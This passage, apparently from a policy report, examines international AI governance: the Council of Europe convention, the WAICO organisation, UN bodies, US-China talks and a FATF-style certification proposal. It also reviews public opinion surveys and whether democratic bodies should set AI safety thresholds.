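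The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts. The first, from June 2022, applied to AI activities whether "undertaken by public or private actors". It also gave people specific rights, such as human review of a decision. By July 2023 the negotiators had removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights.

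The United States was willing to accept binding rules for public bodies and their contractors, but not for other companies. American officials had no law from Congress to support anything wider, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews with people involved in the talks. They wanted the treaty to cover companies only in countries that opted in, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies unless a country opted out. A meeting in January 2024 ended in stalemate. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign.

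The final Article 3 is closer to the American position. Every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, but can do so either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The official explanatory report says these can include voluntary measures. Each country must declare which option it has chosen and can change its declaration at any time, as Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes.

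Each side kept out of the treaty what the other most wanted to include. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments, which had just exempted national security from the AI Act, refused, and the final text leaves it out.

The EU gave up little of its own protection in these compromises, because the AI Act already bound companies in Europe. Hoxtell reports that European negotiators knew this and accepted a looser text in the hope of attracting more countries. The looser text removed most of the treaty's power to raise protection outside Europe.

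### Who was in the room

All 46 member countries had votes on the negotiating committee, while observers such as the United States and Japan did not. Hoxtell nevertheless found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. The United States had influence because other governments wanted its signature, much as the size of its financial market had helped give it influence over the first Basel accord.

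Civil society groups and companies could attend the full meetings but not the drafting group, which only governments could join. The United States proposed excluding them, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, which cites Euractiv. Over the previous two years, civil society observers had taken part in every meeting of the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group was faster and that governments' positions had been leaking.

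ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) describes the letter the groups sent in protest in July 2023. The groups still won some changes, including a requirement to assess effects on human rights. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part but said little. They had realised early on that the treaty would create no direct duties for them, and company attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Companies can therefore get a text they are comfortable with without lobbying hard, if a powerful government already holds their position.

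Outsiders cannot check much of this account because governments' negotiating positions are not public. Stoyanova learned this after asking the committee's secretariat for the negotiating documents in 2025. In this respect, the treaty negotiations were no more open than JTC 21.

Elected representatives have had more say since then. PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports PACE's regret that the final draft did not cover them "to an equal extent", but PACE could not change the text. The European Parliament, which could only accept or reject the convention, approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

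### One ratification out of five

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. It signed on behalf of its 27 members, none of which has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from Council members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain.

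The declarations so far show that the treaty may work quite differently from place to place. The EU will apply it to companies through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little for a firm that already complies with that law. Norway will apply the treaty's own principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". If a private employer in Oslo uses the CV-ranking tool, Norway will have to ensure that rejected applicants have the treaty's safeguards. For an employer in Kyiv, Ukraine might be able to rely on a voluntary code.

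The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024, under President Biden, but ratifying a treaty normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Before the signing, Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, doubted that the Senate would ever agree. The negotiators gave up direct coverage of companies largely to keep the United States in, but the treaty may well come into force without US participation.

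## New international bodies for AI standards, founded and proposed

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. That was quick compared with the Council of Europe's AI convention, which was still not in force more than two years after its adoption. Some researchers want a standards body that leaders could create even faster, with a paragraph in a summit declaration.

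### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Eight more countries soon joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the EU or the G7. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India decided not to join. Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the network of government testing institutes.

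The international law professor Magliveras (2026) reviews the agreement article by article. Under Article 3, WAICO should "align and coordinate" AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, for civilian uses only. It should also train people, match AI suppliers with buyers and support open-source development.

WAICO's backers give different weight to standards. The RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, puts harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The official announcement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), does not mention standards.

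WAICO's Council, which includes all members, decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If all 37 countries ratify the agreement, a quorum is 25 members, and 17 votes carry a decision at a meeting of that size. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so Magliveras worries that WAICO could start as little more than a bilateral arrangement. None of its functions under Article 3 allows it to inspect companies or punish members. Companies may help fund it if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes.

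WAICO may affect standards most by giving China a regular meeting at which to find the allies it needs to pass or block texts in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Members such as Laos could also adopt Chinese standards directly. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead on governance would make little progress without its popular AI models. A ministry that runs its services on a Chinese model has a practical reason to test the model by Chinese methods. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards.

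If WAICO writes its own standards, their status in trade law will be uncertain, because any country may apply to join but the Council must approve the application. Under the WTO's dolphin-safe tuna ruling, a WAICO standard would have a better claim to count as international if the Council routinely admits every applicant.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write an annual report on the evidence about AI. Under the resolution, the report should be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not recommend a legal limit. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that first took place in Geneva in July 2026.

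Neither body can write a binding standard, and Magliveras finds that the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* reports that the Geneva meeting covered standards, but that a quieter and more consequential conversation was about who would do the practical work of testing, sharing information and developing common methods. Finlay (2026) says in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

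The UN Security Council can bind countries, though the United States and China can each veto its decisions. It discussed AI's existential risks in 2026. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, the invited speakers were technology chief executives and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. The panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, was not invited, and nobody from civil society spoke. Many Council members said the Council should not encroach on other UN agencies' work.

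The best argument for a UN body is its membership. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) points out that African countries mostly use frontier models built elsewhere, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and decisions based on foreign data. They at least have a seat at the UN. But Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already concluded that AI poses too many different problems, in too difficult a political climate, for any one global body, and that overlapping institutions were more likely, which is roughly what exists in 2026.

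Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries want to create an international agency to oversee frontier AI. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the idea by the end of October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

### What the United States and China agreed

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026). An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the industry. In November 2024 the two countries agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. The agenda for 2026 talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners was narrower than the wider safety debate, focusing on financial stability and misuse by malicious actors.

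After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

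None of these accounts mentions a common test, a capability limit or a shared standard. Before the meetings, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about. The incident channel will need at least one common definition. American guidance from October does not treat an agent as the primary cause of an incident if an attacker tricked it, and China may well define the primary cause differently.

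### Trager's proposal

Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford University, sees little hope of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December he proposed a body that would not need one. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The new body would work like this:

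1. Leaders or ministers found it in a joint declaration.
2. Its members agree on safety standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulators enforce them.
4. The body assesses countries, not companies. It certifies those that meet the standards and names those that do not.
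5. Members trade AI technology only with countries that pass.

In the last step, members could enforce the standards by refusing AI products whose supply chain runs through a badly regulated country, and by refusing to sell that country chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. Trager notes that many countries control something chipmakers need. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Germany the optics and South Korea memory, while Japan and Taiwan supply essential materials.

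The body could get data from cloud providers and, by agreement, from leading developers. It would not send inspectors into companies. Trager thinks it could start within months, and that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

He had developed most of this earlier with eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) called the body an International AI Organization and were more specific about what countries should regulate. They suggested licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. They proposed certifying countries instead of firms partly to protect secrets, since a developer might show its training methods to its own government but not to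 an international office with staff from rival states.

The 2023 paper also addressed a common weakness of international agreements, which is that no country wants the burden of punishing a violator. To be certified, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Violators would then be punished by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. The paper cites a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims.

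Others have chosen the same model. In a May article in Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued that nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison because nuclear weapons come from state programmes with identifiable facilities, while private firms build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Microsoft has published a study of possible models, with chapters on FATF and civil aviation.

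SCSP, an American think tank, proposes peer review of national regulators and, unlike Trager's plan, votes for companies. States together would have twice as many votes as the companies, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying developers it hosts. If twelve companies qualified, with one vote each, and six were American, the states would share 24 votes and the United States would get about 12 of them. The United States and its six companies would then hold about half of all the votes.

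### How well the Task Force has worked

The G7 created FATF in 1989 with a short passage in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, including Russia, which has been suspended since 2023. About 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It can also act quickly, as when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Countries with serious weaknesses go on a grey list, and the worst go on a black list, which in 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. FATF tells its members to apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries, but banks often stop doing business there altogether. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a risky customer may face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars.

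Independent research mostly supports his view that the lists change what governments do. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries became more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing, partly because of market pressure. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. An earlier study of tax havens by Robert Kudrle found no consistent effect from blacklisting, so the financial damage probably varies a lot.

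FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it covers had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations in law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still implemented them poorly. Three academics, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested compliance by posing as customers and sending more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies, asking for shell companies whose owners nobody could trace. FATF's standards require such firms to check a customer's identity. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries.

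Compliance may be harder to verify than Trager claims. As he says, the body could find out whether the United States makes companies report incidents by reading American laws and orders, without sending inspectors to California, but it would learn only what the law requires. FATF now rates countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and the 2023 paper proposed that the AI body do something similar. To judge whether a national regulator catches dangerous models, an assessor would need to know what was in those models, the information governments and developers least want to share. Data from cloud providers would help establish how much computing a developer uses, but would reveal little about how carefully anyone had tested the resulting model.

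Assessments would also have to be far more frequent. FATF evaluated the United States in 2006 and then not until 2016.

The system's success has done some harm to poor countries. In 2013 the British bank Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, as part of a withdrawal from money-transfer firms that it considered risky. Somalia was on neither list, but serving Somali families abroad was not worth the cost and legal risk to a large bank. FATF says that banks should judge customers case by case, but a bank saves money by dropping a whole country, and no regulator fines it for being too cautious.

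Cloud companies could behave the same way. If a provider earns $200,000 a year in a grey-listed country and the extra checks cost $300,000, it will leave. A hospital there may then lose a diagnostic tool unrelated to dangerous models. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the organisation could monitor firms on behalf of countries that cannot afford a regulator. This would reduce the problem if rich members paid for it.

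The countries that bear these costs have little say over the rules. About 160 of the jurisdictions that follow FATF's standards have no seat and take part through regional bodies. Their parliaments vote on the laws that implement the standards, but FATF may put a country on one of its lists if its parliament votes no. Legislatures would be in much the same position under the AI body Trager proposes. They would not vote on its creation, and they would have to pass its standards or their countries would lose access to chips and models.

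### What aviation and shipping do differently

| | Finance | Aviation | Shipping | Trager's AI body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | FATF | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Not yet founded |
| Legal basis | Summit declaration | Treaty | Treaty | Summit or ministerial declaration |
| Members | 40 | 193 | 176 | Any willing group at first |
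| If a country fails | Banks make extra checks or leave | Other countries can restrict its airlines | Ports can detain its ships | Members restrict trade in AI |

Almost every country belongs to ICAO and IMO, so nobody can say a small group imposed their rules. Both were founded through treaties that took years to negotiate and ratify.

ICAO audits national aviation authorities, and the United States separately checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 the United States downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until the rating was restored in September 2023. China similarly accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. Countries that fail can also get help. After a poor audit in 2016, Kyrgyzstan received training from ICAO staff and from Georgian, Turkish, Ukrainian and American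 experts.

Some shipowners register their vessels wherever the rules are laxest. To counter this, ports can inspect and detain foreign ships. Under the main safety and pollution treaties, ships from countries that have not joined get no better treatment in a member's port, so staying out brings no advantage there.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas a ship has to enter a port and an aircraft has to land. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. The export side of the proposal looks more workable than the import side because chips and the machines that make them are physical goods.

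The 2023 paper also notes that the great powers disagree on AI, whereas they all wanted safe flights, and those with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them. Some might use an international AI monitoring body to find out what their rivals can do.

### If the United States or China failed or stayed out

If the standard required outside evaluation of frontier models, the United States would probably fail an honest assessment today, because no federal law makes such evaluation compulsory. It has only a voluntary review that the president created by order. The EU would not clearly pass either, because its requirement for outside evaluation is in a code of practice that developers can refuse to sign. China has a stronger claim on paper, because its security assessments for public generative AI are generally compulsory, although they partly test for political content.

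The history of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) suggests that a similar body for AI would be lenient with its most powerful members. FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating on identifying the owners of companies in 2006 and again in 2016, yet neither the United States nor any other G7 country has ever been on FATF's blacklist or grey list. Congress passed a law at the start of 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted all domestic companies in March 2025. FATF has been tougher on smaller rich members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them.

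FATF can tolerate one large exception because the United States otherwise supports the system, and American control of dollar payments is much of the reason banks obey. An AI body would depend similarly on American chip designers and cloud companies. If the United States stayed out, smaller markets would have to push the largest one to join, unlike in the first Basel accord. Members could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips, but American data centres would run for years on the chips they already have. The Commerce Department, by contrast, showed in June that it can cut off foreign users of a model in a day. The Netherlands and South Korea would also be risking their relations with an ally.

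Even if the United States signed, it might later withdraw. According to IPS Journal, the OECD agreed on a global minimum corporate tax in 2021, but the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States on returning to office. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its self-enforcing design is vulnerable to such withdrawals. If a key country left, others would have to either cut off trade with it or drop their own restrictions, and a few such departures could make the arrangement collapse.

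The threat to China would be weaker in one respect, because it already faces American limits on advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Tighter restrictions might therefore delay Chinese models by some months but would not stop them. Offering China better chips in return for certification would be a stronger inducement, if Washington were willing. Without such an offer, China could use WAICO to supply its own models to countries that fail the Western test. The likely result would be two groups of countries, each certifying its own members.

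A group of middle-sized countries could avoid some of these problems by setting conditions for companies instead. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose article PYMNTS summarises, want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to open their combined market only to models that have passed pre-release tests and independent audits. An American developer could then qualify even if the United States did not. This would be a Brussels effect planned jointly by several governments, with market revenue as their leverage, since they mostly lack computing power.

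Its weakness is that a developer can withhold a model, as OpenAI did in Italy, and customers in the excluded countries may complain before the developer does. It would also require the international access to models and trade secrets that Trager's design tries to avoid. Brazil and South Africa belong to WAICO, so they could at least bring the same audit requirements into the Chinese-led group. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to have a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

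## What the public wants and how it can influence standards

Governments, companies and researchers have done nearly all the work of designing these international bodies. Surveys give some idea of what everyone else would accept. Most people in most countries want rules for AI, but they agree much less on how strict the rules should be and who should write them.

### How wording changes the answer

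One of the largest surveys, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, but only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that because people answered online, the results may overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies.

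In March and April 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI "should have to disclose that use". On average 80% agreed, ranging from 68% in Japan to 91% in Indonesia. Opinions differed far more on whether AI should do a particular job. In China and India, 76% of people were comfortable with AI doing most of the work of screening job applicants, compared with 18% in France, the lowest figure of any country and the place where the employer in Lyon is using its CV-ranking tool. People can be comfortable with such a tool and still want rules for it, as in China, where 86% of respondents wanted disclosure.

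Two surveys show how much the choice of words matters. In September and October 2025, Ipsos, working for Google, asked about 21,000 adults in 21 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting industries through AI regulation. Overall, 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation; in the United States, the split was 53% to 44%. When a May 2026 poll asked 1,002 registered American voters whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public or to promoting innovation, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Google's question linked innovation to progress in fields such as medicine, but linked regulation only to protecting "industries" rather than the public. A government could cite the first poll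 to justify loosening its rules and the second to justify tightening them.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose from. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and a forced choice hides people who have no opinion. A 2025 survey across all 50 American states asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough, and let people say they were unsure. More than a third said they were unsure, 41% said it would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far.

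How strict people want the rules to be also depends on what they expect AI to do. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Social Europe, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries. Majorities supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents wanted the strictest workplace rules when AI destroyed jobs without raising firms' profits, and much looser rules when it also created jobs. Safety standards don't cover profits or job losses, so even a very strict one could leave many respondents dissatisfied.

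### Whom people trust

American surveys disagree about who should be in charge, largely because they offered respondents different choices. The table compares Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Harvard and Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), and a survey by RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026).

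| Survey | Who answered | What they could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | The three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21% |
| Harvard and Harris | American voters, autumn 2026 | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favour |
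| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 American adults, March and April 2025 | The one body they most trusted "to manage and operate" advanced AI | "None of the above" first, followed by partnerships between countries or between government and business |

The RAND survey did not offer independent experts as an option, and running a model is different from writing rules for it. Its respondents were much more certain that somebody should oversee the most capable systems, and 78% rated the importance of oversight at six or higher out of ten. They were keen for the United States to lead in AI, yet many preferred a multinational partnership to their own government. In the Fox News poll, 51% of voters favoured working with other countries and 49% preferred the United States to act alone.

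Outside the United States, whom people trust most to regulate AI depends heavily on which countries are polled. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries in spring 2025, nine of them in the EU. The median share who trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A year later, Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covered 13,696 adults in 12 other places, mostly middle-income countries such as Ghana, Peru and Pakistan. There, China came first with 43%, ahead of the United States with 35% and the EU with 34%.

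These figures suggest that the "Brussels effect" may be less welcome in Pakistan than in Germany. They do not show that trust moved from the EU to China, because the two surveys covered different countries. The answers also reflect people's general opinion of a country. Among Peruvians who liked China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, against 26% of those who did not. In half of the 12 places, people trusted their own country more than any of the three powers.

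### People who studied the question first

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), helped to commission two citizens' juries that had to weigh one kind of protection against another, which most survey respondents have never had to do. Each jury's 18 members spent five days hearing evidence and debating it. They compared three AI systems, some more accurate and others better at explaining their decisions, in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme.

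The jurors preferred accuracy for the two medical uses but valued explanations at least as highly for the other two. A stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, whereas a rejected applicant can use an explanation to improve the next application or to spot discrimination. The jurors voted at the end of the five days, so their votes show an informed opinion but not how far the evidence had changed it. A survey that asked only whether AI should explain its decisions would probably have missed the difference between the settings.

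The ICO used the result in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context when they decide what to explain. It is not binding, and 36 people cannot represent a country, but few other texts on AI include anything so specific that came from ordinary citizens.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants did not study any evidence first, so the exercise was closer to an open-ended survey than to a jury. Anthropic alone decided which of their principles to keep. It trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for Claude 3.

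### Whether acceptable risk needs democratic approval

The argument for giving elected bodies the final say over safety thresholds has three premises:

1. Safety thresholds contain value judgements.
2. The people affected should have a say in those judgements.
3. Technical bodies do not give them one.

The first premise is hard to dispute for thresholds. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models for dangerous biological knowledge, and ten are dangerous. A strict pass mark stops nine of the dangerous models but also 30 safe ones. A lenient mark stops six dangerous models and five safe ones. Engineers can measure these error rates, but they have no special knowledge of whether stopping three more dangerous models is worth holding back 25 more safe ones. The premise is much weaker for standards such as the format of a log entry, which involve hardly any value judgement.

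The second premise is reasonable but doesn't specify who counts as affected. Rejected applicants do, but so do the employer, the seller of the tool and people abroad. French users lost access to Anthropic's models in June because of an American decision, and they would have had no say even if Congress had voted on it. The people affected also disagree, as the French and Chinese answers about hiring show. If both countries must share one international threshold, it will go against the views of one public. This is a reason to prefer common minimums, which each parliament can exceed.

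The third premise is overstated, because consumer groups and trade unions do help to draft European AI standards, though without a vote. In *Beyond Code*, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) interviewed six people from civil society groups that had worked on the EU's AI Act or the Council of Europe's treaty. The groups had formal ways to take part but often struggled to be heard. The sample is small, but the findings are consistent with what happened in JTC 21. It would be more accurate to say that technical bodies let affected people speak but give them no power to decide the outcome.

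### When delegation is justified

Someone can accept all three premises and still think that experts should set the thresholds. Legislatures often delegate difficult decisions, and people may care more about good results than about who made the decision. Central banks set interest rates, which affect jobs and mortgages, without asking voters. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a paper on standards bodies, accepts that precedent for delegating to experts but objects to how standards bodies do the job, because company representatives dominate many of them and the public sees little of their work.

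EU standard-setting for AI lacks several of the checks that apply to central banks. Elected politicians usually give a central bank a goal, such as low inflation, and choose the people who run it. Inflation figures are public, and a legislature that dislikes the results can change the bank's mandate. The AI Act sets no comparable goal for acceptable risk, elected politicians do not choose the members of JTC 21, and nobody publishes a regular figure for harm from high-risk AI.

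Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that elected bodies can still change the rules, as Colorado's legislature did when it replaced its AI law. If a committee published a limit of 80% for the hiring tool, the European Parliament could debate the figure and change the law. But if each provider sets its own limit, as the draft European standard allows, there are thousands of private figures and no common one for Parliament to overrule. The case for delegation is therefore much stronger when the committee sets the limit itself than when it leaves the choice to companies.

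The public might well agree to delegate decisions to experts on those terms, provided the experts do not work for the firms concerned. In Navigator's survey, independent experts were the most popular choice, and more than twice as many people picked them as picked AI companies.

### What each channel has changed

Public comments have changed at least one important AI guideline. In July 2024 NIST's AI testing institute published a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. After receiving dozens of comments, it issued a second draft in January 2025 with more detail on how to evaluate models, new appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and more attention to open models. The second draft also put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

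The added detail on evaluation makes the guidance more demanding, but the focus on marginal risk makes it easier to justify releasing a model when similar ones are already available. The comments came mostly from companies, academics and organised groups, since few other people read technical drafts. In Lithuania, the public enquiry on the Chinese-led data quality standard drew no comments.

Formal objections can be powerful, but governments are better placed to use them than citizens. In 2015 the European Commission acted on a complaint that drivers of earth-moving machinery could not see well enough around their machines. It stopped manufacturers from relying on the visibility part of the machinery standard to show that they met the law. A member state or the European Parliament could object to an AI standard in the same way.

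Free access to standards helps people criticise a text but does not oblige anyone to listen. The EU court's 2024 ruling covers finished standards, whose wording the committee has already settled, so access to drafts would be more useful. BSI, the British standards body, already lets anyone who registers on its website read drafts and comment on them for free, whereas its German counterpart, DIN, charges for copies.

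Citizens' panels have a short but fairly good record, since the ICO and Anthropic both used some of the advice they received, though both also chose the questions. A standards committee could ask a panel how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject, and publish its reasons if it did not follow the panel's answer. This would cost far less than training the public to read technical drafts.

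Ki and colleagues found that civil society groups could also influence policy from outside, through campaigns and public pressure. This may be the most important route to follow in the United States. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, still far below the 61% who named inflation. Congress had three major AI bills before it by early December, though the year's security incidents may have prompted them as much as the polls did.
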